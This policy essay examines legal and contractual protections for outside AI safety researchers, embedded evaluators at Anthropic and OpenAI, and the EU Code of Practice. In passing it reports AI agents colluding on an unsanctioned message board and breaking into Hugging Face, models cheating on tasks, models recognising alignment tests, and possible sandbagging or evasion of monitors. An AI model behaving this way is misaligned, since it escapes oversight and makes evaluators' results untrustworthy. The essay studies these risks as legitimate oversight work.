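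The companies have put more effort into testing by invitation. OpenAI (2025) reported that its red teaming network helps it identify cybersecurity, biological, chemical and societal risks, and that it had also worked with METR and Apollo Research, which evaluate advanced models. OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* invited safety researchers to apply to test its next models before release. Anthropic has given METR and the British and American governments' AI testing institutes access to its models, and it provides free credits to some researchers. In the autumn of 2026, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reported that both companies were expanding their work with third-party evaluators, amid doubts about the evaluators' independence and the state of the science. The plan to place evaluators inside companies continues this approach.

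OpenAI's safety bounty of March 2026 is open to a wider public but focuses narrowly on AI agents that take harmful actions, leaks of proprietary information, and ways of evading the company's account controls. It excludes general jailbreaks. However, researchers can apply to join the private campaigns that OpenAI periodically runs on particular dangers, such as biological risks in GPT-5.

The university team that tested a chatbot's answers about self-harm would have difficulty qualifying for any of these programs. Anthropic's model safety bounty is mainly about biological threats. OpenAI's public bounty may consider other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have a discrete fix. Self-harm instructions in 4% of replies would meet the first condition, but probably not the second. The team could still report its findings to either company without payment. That would reveal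 that it had sent thousands of forbidden prompts, so the company's policy on legal action and account closures would matter.

### HackerOne's safe harbor, clause by clause

HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, the text that its clients have been able to adopt since January 2026, fits on a single page.

A company that adopts HackerOne's statement declares that good-faith AI research is authorized. The 2024 draft authorized only "security research" and cited the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and similar state laws. HackerOne's version covers testing for any "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome", which clearly includes testing whether a chatbot gives harmful advice. It also cites no statute, which may make it more useful to researchers outside the United States.

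The protection applies to research on the company's own AI systems that the researcher reports "while this program is active". A researcher who tests a model in April and reports the results in June could therefore be unprotected if the program closes in May. HackerOne's rule against withdrawing a safe harbor retroactively may not help, because under this wording the protection arguably does not apply until the researcher reports. The 2024 draft also required researchers to report flaws promptly, but its protection did not depend on a program staying open.

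The company then exempts the research, "on a limited basis", from any restriction in its terms of service or usage policy that might interfere with it. This exemption closely matches the waiver in the 2024 draft.

The company also promises not to bring legal action against the researcher, including for bypassing technological measures. It promises not to "report" researchers either, which the 2024 draft did not include. This presumably means reporting them to the authorities, which would partly address the worry that a company can't bind a prosecutor. But unlike the 2024 draft, HackerOne's wording doesn't expressly rule out legal threats, so a company's lawyer could argue that a threatening letter is not yet legal action.

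If someone else sues the researcher, the company will take steps to make it known that the researcher acted in good faith. The 2024 draft included the same promise without conditions. Under HackerOne's text, the researcher has to ask, and the company only has to share the information it has. The company doesn't offer to pay for a lawyer in either version.

HackerOne's definition of good faith follows the Justice Department's fairly closely, but researchers must use their findings mainly to make the AI system, or the people who use it, safer. This may be a problem for the artist Reid Southen, who tested whether Midjourney's image generator copied other people's work. He wanted to protect artists, many of whom had never used the product. HackerOne also gives examples of conduct that may not qualify, such as withholding findings until the company pays, taking sensitive data, or copying a system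 to build a competing one.

A company can only authorize research on systems it owns or controls. Suppose an airline adopts the statement for a customer service chatbot that runs on another developer's model. A researcher who gets the chatbot to produce hate speech would have the airline's promise, but that promise would not bind the model's developer, who could still object.

### Accounts and appeals under HackerOne's text

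The statement does not protect a researcher's account, because it contains no promise to refrain from suspensions, relax rate limits or reinstate anyone. A suspended researcher could reasonably argue that the company had exempted the research from its usage policy and so could not punish it as a violation. But many companies' terms have allowed them to close an account without giving a reason, and closing an account is not legal action.

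The statement also lacks the appeals process that the 2024 proposal called for. If a company and a researcher can't agree on whether research was in good faith, HackerOne's guidance refers them to best practices and standards, but it doesn't specify who would apply those standards if they still disagreed. A company could therefore adopt HackerOne's text in full and still close the self-harm team's account on the third day without hearing an appeal.

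Companies could do more to avoid suspending researchers' accounts. Anthropic's security bounty requires researchers to open their test accounts with an email address from HackerOne and to include their HackerOne username in every request. Staff can then see who is behind suspicious traffic before suspending an account. The same labels would work for tests of a model's behavior, at least for researchers willing to identify themselves in advance.

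### Which developers protect research on model behavior

In February 2025, Klyman and colleagues repeated the 2024 survey's finding that none of seven leading developers offered comprehensive protection. The policies of four large developers promised the following on the dates shown. The entries for Google and Meta come from the 2024 survey, and their policies may have changed since. The survey did not cover Microsoft or xAI.

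| Developer | Date | Legal protection for security research | Legal protection for research on model behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2024 | Yes | Yes, if the research follows the bounty rules |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | Yes, at its sole discretion | No; jailbreaks and model content are out of scope |
| Google | March 2024 | None found | None found |
| Meta | March 2024 | Yes, at its sole discretion | Only for privacy and security flaws in Llama 2, such as leaks of training data |

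OpenAI made the broadest promise, but its more recent announcements do not repeat it. The March 2026 post about the safety bounty describes what the company will pay for and does not mention a safe harbor. In its general disclosure policy, as of June 2026, OpenAI welcomes hackers who act in good faith and refers them to the bounty page for the rules. Its policy for cataloging security vulnerabilities excludes jailbreaks and directs people to separate channels. None of this withdraws the 2024 promise, but a researcher would be wise to check the current bounty rules before relying on it.

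Anthropic's position is clearer and less generous. In its bounty rules of May 2026, the company promises not to take legal action over security research if, in its "sole determination", the researcher made a good-faith effort to follow the rules. Participants in its invitation-only model safety bounty may attack the model Anthropic provides for that purpose. Anyone else may email a jailbreak to the company, but the rules include no promise to protect them for finding it.

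HackerOne's launch announcement in January 2026 named no company that had adopted the new text, and its guidance for clients names no AI developer that has. The announcement does list Anthropic as a customer. Anthropic's previous disclosure program, which stopped taking reports in May 2026, carried HackerOne's older safe harbor for security research. The AI safe harbor field is blank in the entries for both that program and the bounty that replaced it. A blank field is weaker evidence than a refusal, but both programs exclude jailbreaks, which suggests that Anthropic has not adopted the text. OpenAI ran its security bounty on Bugcrowd, a competing platform, so to adopt the text it would probably have to copy HackerOne's wording into its own rules.

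## The plan to place evaluators inside companies

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to embed outside evaluators in the company. OpenAI followed with a similar pledge, and by early December six large technology companies had agreed to hire outside auditors. But only a few organizations will get inside access, and so far the companies have chosen which ones.

### What an ordinary account cannot show

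A university team that asks a chatbot about self-harm can measure how often the finished model gives dangerous instructions, but it can't see how the company trained the model, what earlier versions did on the company's computers, or why managers thought the model was safe to release.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) describes three risks that tests of a finished model tend to miss. A model may do serious harm inside the company long before its release, for instance by tampering with its successor's training. Safety also depends on the company's procedures, for example on whether its monitoring covers every internal use of the model. And a model that recognizes a test may behave differently than in ordinary use.

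Apollo had an interest in making this case, because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator itself, but a recent incident supports its argument. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, the nonprofit evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. No customer could have noticed this behavior, and Apollo points out that tests of the final model could not have caught it either, because it arose much earlier in development.

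Deeper access can also change how evaluators interpret a reassuring result. OpenAI describes a test in which Apollo gave GPT-5.5 reason to think that high scores might block its release. The model answered correctly anyway, so it did not seem to be hiding its abilities. Someone with an ordinary account would have seen only those answers, but Apollo could also read the model's reasoning traces, which record its intermediate steps. In 52% of the samples, Apollo found signs that the model suspected its alignment was being tested.

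A company could publish its internal records to settle such questions, but some of those records would help attackers or competitors. Suppose it claims that a monitoring system catches agents that try to leave their test environment. The best proof would include the system's code and a list of the attempts it missed, which would also show an attacker how to evade it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives this risk as the main reason for placing evaluators inside companies. The evaluators see the sensitive material, then share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public.

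An early result suggests that the public can learn something this way. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared a private version of its report and extensive unpublished data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold by then. A customer could hardly have judged whether they had, because that depended on how much the models were speeding up Anthropic's own research.

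### The commitments from September to December 2026

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced the plan in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), in which he argued for slowing the improvement of AI so that safety work could keep up. As a first step, each leading company would give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess both its finished models and how it trained them. Amodei committed Anthropic to this step without waiting for its competitors and promised that evaluators could publish without the company's approval.

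*Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported Anthropic's commitment on September 12. OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman pledged the same day that his company would do likewise, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

Six days later Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Faculty will red team models, test their safeguards and assess their alignment, meaning whether they pursue the aims their developers intended. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in capacity for this kind of evaluation.

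OpenAI set out its own terms on September 22, publishing four areas for outside assessors to work on and seven principles for them to follow (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). One principle gives OpenAI time to fix the problems assessors find before they publish their findings.

The White House then gave the idea some support through the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on September 29. The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. Anthropic says the signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company could probably honor that pledge without embedding anyone, since an external auditor might only review documents the company provides.

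On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had started giving METR employee-like access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR staff received company equipment and a workspace in Anthropic's offices, though Anthropic could require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and was in early talks with several other organizations, including Hugging Face.

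OpenAI named its first evaluators a month later, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose METR, Apollo, Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, and Transluce, a research organization that investigates AI systems. The known arrangements at the two companies differ a good deal in scope:

| Company | Embedded evaluator | Announced | Task | Known scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
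| Anthropic | Accenture | September 18 | Red teaming, alignment assessments and tests of safeguards | At least $1 billion expected from each side over five years |
| Anthropic | METR | October 15 | Risk assessments | Six staff |
| OpenAI | Apollo | November 16 | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months |
| OpenAI | METR | November 16 | Misaligned behavior during training, and a planned test of monitoring | One large training run in the first phase |
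| OpenAI | Transluce | November 16 | Quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests | Six weeks |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | November 16 | Monitoring and debugging of training | Not stated |

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many AI safety researchers were disappointed by OpenAI's program, which they thought fell far short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI gives assessors some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs. METR can set its own priorities, but only within one selected training run and the access the two sides have agreed on. If it found a clue pointing to a different run, it would have to ask for more access.

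Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, praised the choice of assessors and welcomed the program as voluntary progress, but concluded that it did not meet Altman's pledge. His conclusion seems right on the published terms, although OpenAI calls this a first phase and may widen access later.

Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Accord signatories Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. For the four companies other than Anthropic and OpenAI, hiring an auditor could be a much smaller change than hosting an embedded team.

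### What the companies ask of evaluators

Anthropic's criteria for evaluators include expertise and independence. Evaluators should be able to assess the most advanced models and know how a test can mislead, for instance when a model only pretends to share its trainers' aims. They should also hold no shares in the company they evaluate and not depend on it financially or operationally.

Accenture does not clearly meet the second criterion. Anthropic pays it directly, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's money. But it also makes money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI, and a public finding that a major supplier's models were unsafe might hurt that business.

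OpenAI has written more about the quality of the evidence. In its May 2026 playbook, the company recommends that evaluators state exactly which claim a test is meant to support. A test might measure the most a model can do, how well a safeguard resists attack, or how several models compare under equal conditions. Each aim needs a different setup. A fair comparison gives every model the same tools and budget, but a test of the most a model can do should use the strongest tools a capable user would plausibly have.

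The setup matters because today's models work through software, called a harness, that lets them use tools, remember earlier steps and retry after mistakes. A weak harness or a small budget of tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes) can make a capable model look harmless. In one British government test of hacking ability, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising when the budget ran out. OpenAI says that a score obtained in this way is only a lower bound on the model's ability.

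OpenAI also wants evaluators to check for effects that distort a score:

- The model may exploit a flaw in the scoring and get credit without doing the task.
- It may refuse tasks that it is able to do, or deliberately do badly because it has recognized the test.
- It may have seen the answers in its training data.
- The task itself may be impossible, because a file is missing or the scoring is wrong.

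These checks can change a result substantially. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that would take a person roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had cheated on some of the tasks. METR lowered its estimate to about 6 hours when it counted only successes without cheating.

The recommendations are sensible, and they would improve tests by unaffiliated researchers too. But the playbook explicitly leaves open how outsiders should evaluate misalignment, which is the main subject of the embedded assessments that OpenAI announced six months later. For example, Apollo will examine the claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, but there is no agreed method for establishing this, no matter how good the evaluators' access is.

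The playbook also sets a standard that outsiders with ordinary accounts will struggle to meet. OpenAI gives some evaluators reasoning traces and advice on getting the best performance from its models. If companies and regulators trust only tests done with such help, they could dismiss a sound study of a chatbot's behavior because its author lacked the right connections. A study should not need reasoning traces to show that a chatbot gave self-harm advice.

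### The company chooses and often pays

An evaluator who wants another contract has a reason to avoid upsetting the client. Even if evaluators are honest, the client's choice among them can distort the result. Suppose three competent firms would examine the same evidence and judge the risk to be low, moderate and high, respectively. A client that knows their general outlooks can hire the first firm and get a sincere but unrepresentative report.

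Anthropic concedes part of this. Stanciuc reports that when the company announced the Accenture deal, it said that pooled or government sources should pay for such work, and that it was paying directly because neither existed yet. In a pooled system, companies would pay into a common fund that pays the evaluators. Evaluators would have less to fear from displeasing a client, who would no longer control their income.

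But pooling the money would not help much if each company still picked its own evaluator. Anthropic's proposals for regulation address both problems. The Decoder reports that developers would have to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them. A system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient one. Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture would probably not satisfy the first rule.

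METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by refusing cash from AI companies. It does accept free use of their models for research, which *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues is worth millions of dollars. Gyges adds that METR recently received $10 million from a program at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. The program's money came from Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker whose main donors are investors in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that the donors expected the money to reach METR but admits that this can't be proved.

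Personal ties may matter as much as money. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

METR's best reply is its published work. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR wrote that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. Anthropic gave METR deeper access eight months later, so it evidently did not punish the criticism. This is good evidence that a friendly evaluator can disagree in public. It is weaker evidence of what would happen if METR's conclusion could delay a profitable model, because neither the February review nor the November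 one found that the risk was high.

Drawing evaluators from a wider field would reduce the social ties, but it could also reduce expertise, because people who understand how these models are trained have often worked at the companies or know people who work there. Accenture is socially more distant from Anthropic than METR is, but has closer commercial ties. Using both is better than relying on either alone, provided Anthropic cannot quote only the more favorable report.

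### Access that a company can withdraw

A company can stop an embedded evaluator without a lawsuit, by deactivating their badge. Gyges makes this point about METR, whose staff must know that Anthropic can remove them at will. Anthropic's commitment is voluntary, so the company can end it. Nolan's article called the access "permanent", but Amodei's word was "ongoing".

Because the pilots are short, OpenAI could retaliate against an evaluator without removing it. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Apollo's lasts four months. If either published an embarrassing report, OpenAI could invite a different evaluator next time. Outsiders would find it very hard to tell whether this was retaliation or an ordinary change of plan.

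Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Both work among employees and see records that customers never do, but they differ in authority. Bank supervisors work for the government, and a bank can't remove them because it disliked their last report. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks more broadly whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. Karpf notes that when Amodei proposed slowing the race, Anthropic was leading it and preparing to sell shares to the public.

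Competition gives companies some reason to keep their word. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that responsible practices spread because job candidates ask about them. Amodei encourages new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. Altman's quick response in September fits this account, but the narrower program OpenAI launched in November suggests that competitors may copy an announcement more readily than the access it promises.

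Dismissing a well-known evaluator would also attract attention, particularly after a chief executive had promised to let it in. This deterrent is weakest for small evaluators and for contracts that quietly expire, because people are less likely to notice. Amodei evidently doesn't think voluntary promises are enough, since the second essay includes embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation.

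### Whether access produces sound evidence

Evaluators inside a company can still reach the wrong conclusion, and there are too few of them to watch everything. Gyges puts METR's staff at about 35, compared with thousands at Anthropic, and only six METR staff received access in October. Evaluators can choose important questions and examine samples, as financial auditors do, but sampling works only if the evaluators decide what to sample.

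More money could pay for more specialists. If Anthropic spread $1 billion evenly over five years, the $200 million a year would cover 400 specialists at $500,000 each. But the company has described the $1 billion as an expected investment in capacity, and neither side has committed to a team of that size.

Even when evaluators have access to good evidence, they may find it hard to interpret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR reported that much of the evidence it could not publish had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about what it meant.

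Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, questions whether evaluators should concentrate on verification. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies' safety claims are too vague to confirm or disprove. If a company claims that its monitoring is "robust", an evaluator can read every log and still not know what would make the claim false. Cotra would rather evaluators investigate open questions as scientists do and publish as much of their evidence as possible.

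Publishing methods and evidence would also let outside experts judge the evaluators. They could notice that an evaluator had tested an easy case or ignored an obvious explanation. They can't tell a thorough investigation from a lenient one if they see only a verdict. Publication is the most promising answer to the problem of lenient evaluators, but it conflicts with the secrecy that led Anthropic to bring evaluators inside. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Anyone with an account can repeat a published test of a chatbot, at least until the company changes the model, but only a few people could repeat a study of unreleased models and confidential logs.

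### What a few chosen firms leave untested

The embedded evaluators are mostly studying whether companies could lose control of their models, including through deception, sabotage and the automation of AI research. Accenture has a wider remit and, because it knows how businesses use AI, may find problems that safety researchers overlook. But none of the arrangements is mainly about whether a chatbot gives women worse career advice, fails in a language with few speakers or reproduces an illustrator's work.

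Unaffiliated researchers find such flaws partly because they differ from one another. Reid Southen tested Midjourney because he was an artist who cared about copying, and a consulting firm might never have thought to pay for such a test. A company could hire ten more evaluators and still miss flaws that a nurse, a teacher or a Yoruba speaker would quickly notice.

Supporters of embedding don't propose to abolish outside testing, but companies might treat the new programs as a substitute for it. A company with METR in its offices can tell a legislator that independent experts have full access to its systems, while its usage policy still forbids the self-harm study. The two kinds of evaluation could instead support each other. Anthropic wants embedded evaluators to verify that it keeps its safety commitments. If a company promised not to suspend good-faith researchers, an evaluator with access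 to its enforcement records could check how many it had suspended and whether it had given proper reasons.

### Which protections each evaluator needs

The two safe harbors offer a waiver of the usage policy, a promise that the company won't sue, and a way to get a suspended account back. These are the main things an unaffiliated researcher needs, but they matter much less to an embedded evaluator, who already has permission to do the agreed work.

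Embedded evaluators face other kinds of reprisal. To see trade secrets, they normally have to accept a duty of confidentiality, and a company could sue them for revealing too much. Unaffiliated researchers who only read a chatbot's answers have usually made no such promise. Embedded evaluators therefore need an agreement that states clearly what is confidential, and the company's promise not to sue over anything the agreement allows.

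Evaluators' access and income also need protection. A fixed term would help, with advance notice and written reasons if the company ended it early, and so would funding that does not depend on the findings. OpenAI's protocols include a process for resolving disputes, disclosure of conflicts of interest, and cooling-off periods, which in other industries stop an evaluator from moving straight into a job with the client. An evaluator hoping for such a job has much the same reason to be lenient as one hoping for another contract.

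Some retaliation would be harder to prove than a dismissal. Staff could answer requests slowly, send incomplete files or stop inviting the evaluators to meetings. A record of what the evaluators requested and when they received it would make this easier to detect. Employees who speak frankly to evaluators also need protection, because the company can punish them even if it leaves the evaluators alone.

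One person may need both sets of protections. Suppose a member of Apollo's team finishes the four months at OpenAI and later tests a released model through an ordinary account. The researcher will probably still be bound by confidentiality but will no longer have special permission. If the new tests involve forbidden prompts, OpenAI could close the account and could also claim that the researcher relied on secrets learned during the placement. A university researcher who had never worked inside the company would risk only losing the account.

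## The case for putting law behind the promises

Embedded evaluators and unaffiliated researchers both depend on promises the company wrote. Embedded evaluators normally have a signed contract, while unaffiliated researchers rely on a page on the company's website, which the company can edit at any time. Some researchers, security firms and legislators therefore want governments to protect good-faith testing. They have won very little in the United States so far. The European Union has gone further, though mainly for evaluators the companies select.

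### What a published promise is worth in court

Suppose a company publishes a legal safe harbor, the university team runs its self-harm study under it, and the company sues anyway. A claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) would probably fail, because the company had authorized the testing in advance. The company can't withdraw that permission for prompts the team has already sent.

The team could answer a claim for breach of contract by arguing waiver, meaning that the company knowingly gave up its right to enforce the terms. It could also argue estoppel, which stops a party from going back on a promise that someone else has reasonably relied on to their detriment. A team that sent 5,000 otherwise forbidden prompts because the company's website allowed them has plainly relied on the promise.

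Both arguments depend on how clearly the company wrote its promise. OpenAI's 2024 rules protected research on model behavior but put jailbreaks out of scope, so its lawyers could argue that no one should have relied on them when testing jailbreaks. A sole-discretion clause is worse for researchers, because a company that promised only to spare people it judged to be acting in good faith can say that it never promised a particular team anything. Terms of service also often include a clause that the company doesn't waive a rule by failing to enforce it. A safe harbor should therefore override any conflicting agreement, as OpenAI's did.

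The team could also complain to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a federal ban on deceptive business practices. The FTC has acted against companies that broke promises in their privacy policies, and a company that advertised a safe harbor and then sued researchers would have done something similar. But the team could not bring that case itself. The FTC would have to conclude that the promise was likely to mislead customers about something that mattered to them, and it might have little interest in a promise that affected a few dozen academics.

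These doctrines are much less useful for enforcing a technical safe harbor. If the company closed the team's account after promising "all reasonable efforts" to avoid doing so, the team would have to sue and show that the company had not made those efforts. Its measurable loss might be a few hundred dollars in fees, and few lawyers would take the case for that amount. A court order to reopen the account would be more useful, but it could easily come after the study ended.

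A company can also withdraw its promise going forward. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a firm violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by continuing to access Facebook after receiving a cease-and-desist letter. If an AI company withdrew its safe harbor three weeks into a six-week study, the research team could defend the work it had already done but would have to stop.

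A company's promise does not bind prosecutors or other possible plaintiffs, and existing federal protections only partly fill this gap. Security researchers have an exemption from section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which bans bypassing technical protections. But disclose.io, which promotes safe harbors for security research, points out in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) that the exemption expressly provides no defense under other laws, including the CFAA.

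Legal scholars had already disagreed about how to protect researchers in ordinary software security. Amit Elazari's *Private Ordering Shaping Cybersecurity Policy* (2018) found that many companies' bug bounty programs invited hackers to test their systems without clearly authorizing them to do so, which left the hackers with the legal risk. Elazari wanted companies to fix this with standard wording, and HackerOne's statement for AI research follows the same approach. Daniel Etcovich and Thyla van der Merwe, in *Coming in from the Cold* (2018), wanted Congress to write the safe harbor into a statute. The statute would protect researchers who followed a responsible disclosure process from liability under both the CFAA and section 1201, even if the company had promised them nothing.

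Better wording would help with most of the problems in the team's imagined lawsuit, but researchers at a company that refuses to adopt it would still need a statute.

### The 2024 request for a copyright exemption

AI researchers have asked the federal government for one legal protection and failed to get it. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions from section 1201 on the advice of the Register of Copyrights. In 2023, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption for research into bias in generative AI. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Section 1201 NPRM Includes Petitions for New Exemptions* (2023) reported that the exemption would have let researchers bypass access controls on AI platforms and share their findings and their techniques for exposing bias.

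The request grew during the proceeding. Supporters wanted it to cover "trustworthiness" research in general, including tests for sexually explicit or copyright-infringing outputs, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*. Elazari, Longpre, and the Hacking Policy Council's Harley Geiger spoke in favor at the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Public Hearing* in April 2024.

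HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* explains the basis of its case: security researchers had won an exemption in 2015, but it was unclear whether this also covered people who test AI for discrimination, inaccuracy or infringement. The academics who joined the proceeding also objected to account closures. Senator Mark Warner supported HackerOne's request in a letter to the Copyright Office. In *HackerOne Applauds Senator Warner's Support for Legal Protection of AI Red Teaming*, Cohen quotes Warner's view that research into harmful outputs "is essential to ensuring public safety and equity".

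The opponents included AACS, which licenses the copy protection on Blu-ray discs. According to IBM's *Debate rages over DMCA Section 1201 exemption for generative AI*, they mainly objected that the exemption was too broad, that its factual record was "sparse", and that it was a belated attempt to stretch the security exemption to cover generative AI. The Hacking Policy Council replied that the proposal covered only computer programs and only people doing good-faith research under set conditions, much like exemptions the Office had granted before.

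IPWatchdog reported that opponents also said supporters hadn't shown that the research itself would be noninfringing. That objection is weak against a study of biased career advice, which doesn't need to reproduce anyone's work, but stronger against research like Reid Southen's tests for copied images.

Shira Perlmutter, then the Register, recommended against the exemption in October 2024, and the Librarian followed her advice. She thought an exemption would not solve the researchers' difficulties because section 1201 had not caused them. The Office considered section 1201 "ill-suited to address fundamental policy issues with new technologies" (quoted in Ritti, 2024, *US Copyright Office adds three classes of temporary exemptions*). Perlmutter acknowledged that research into AI trustworthiness was important and suggested that Congress or other agencies might be better placed to deal with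 it. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration had reached a different conclusion.

Perlmutter's main point was sound, and the Office's opinion that ordinary prompting doesn't violate section 1201 gave researchers much of what the exemption would have. But an opinion doesn't bind the courts as an exemption would. The decision also left the larger problem to Congress, which had no obligation to address it.

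In the round now under way, the Register of Copyrights intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which will go through a full review (U.S. Copyright Office, *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026). The security exemption should therefore remain in force until 2030. Disclose.io's *Policy Pulse* (2026) counted four petitions to renew it.

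The Copyright Office has grouped the requests for new or broader exemptions, together with the one for medical devices, into ten classes. Supporters must submit their evidence by December 7, 2026, and opponents by February 22, 2027. Any new exemption for AI research would have to fit one of those classes and would start in October 2027. Its supporters would need a much fuller record than they had in 2024, with actual cases in which section 1201 stopped someone's work.

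### What researchers and HackerOne want from the government

Three of the researchers behind the original safe harbor proposal took their case to policymakers in June 2024. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that companies implicitly threaten to ban people who demonstrate safety flaws. They wrote that Congress encourages companies to offer bounties and legal protection for security research, but not yet for AI safety research. They wanted the government to close that gap, partly because undiscovered flaws could threaten national security. In their February 2025 policy brief with other colleagues, they called a safe harbor for good-faith research a "top priority for policymakers".

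HackerOne made a narrower request, asking the Justice Department for guidance on AI research. The department could provide it without waiting for Congress by extending its 2022 charging policy beyond research on security flaws. A researcher could then show a university lawyer an official statement that testing a chatbot for biased or dangerous answers counts as good-faith research.

The department should probably issue wider guidance, since doing so would take little effort. But the guidance would protect few people, because prosecutors are already unlikely to charge a professor for typing forbidden questions into a chatbot. The professor is much more likely to lose an account, and the department's charging policy does not affect that.

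The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has come closer to what the researchers want. Disclose.io notes that the institute's draft guidance on misuse of AI would have developers publish rules for reporting flaws, offer a safe harbor to outsiders who test in good faith, and give extra help to researchers they have vetted. The guidance is voluntary, and NIST had not finished it by August 2026, about 17 months after it stopped taking comments on the second draft. But legislators could make it mandatory, or federal agencies could insist on its terms when they buy AI services. A company that wanted such a contract would then have to protect even researchers who had no connection with the government.

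### What companies have promised in Europe

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) also contains a safe harbor. The Commission released the voluntary Code in July 2025 to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code's Safety and Security chapter applies only to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones.

Signatories to the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must have independent external evaluators test models with systemic risk as part of their risk assessment. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) notes that this requirement stayed in the Code despite earlier discussions about removing it. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki, a company can skip the outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe" to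 one already shown to comply, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator.

The second duty begins once the model is on the market. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to it, including a version with the fewest safeguards, and publish the criteria by which they choose among applicants. They also promise not to retaliate against these evaluators, legally or technically, for their testing or for publishing what they find. The promise holds as long as the evaluators meet five conditions:

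- They don't deliberately disrupt the service, unless the company has allowed it.
- They don't deliberately access or use confidential user data unlawfully. If they come across such data, they collect only what they need, don't spread it, and delete it as soon as the law allows.
- They don't deliberately use their access for anything that poses a significant risk to public safety.
- They don't use their findings to threaten the company, its users or others. Publishing on an agreed timetable doesn't count as a threat.
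- They follow the company's published disclosure procedure. That procedure can't delay publication by more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases, for instance if the findings would materially increase the risk.

The conditions resemble those in the researchers' 2024 proposal, but the waiting period is about six weeks instead of 90 days. The promise covers both lawsuits and account closures, which HackerOne's text does not, and the company cannot decide on its own who acted in good faith.

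Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI all signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Google signed although the 2024 survey of company policies had found that it gave outside researchers no protection, even for work on security. Anthropic's public rules still don't protect people who find jailbreaks uninvited, but the company has accepted a duty not to retaliate against evaluators who test its models under the Code.

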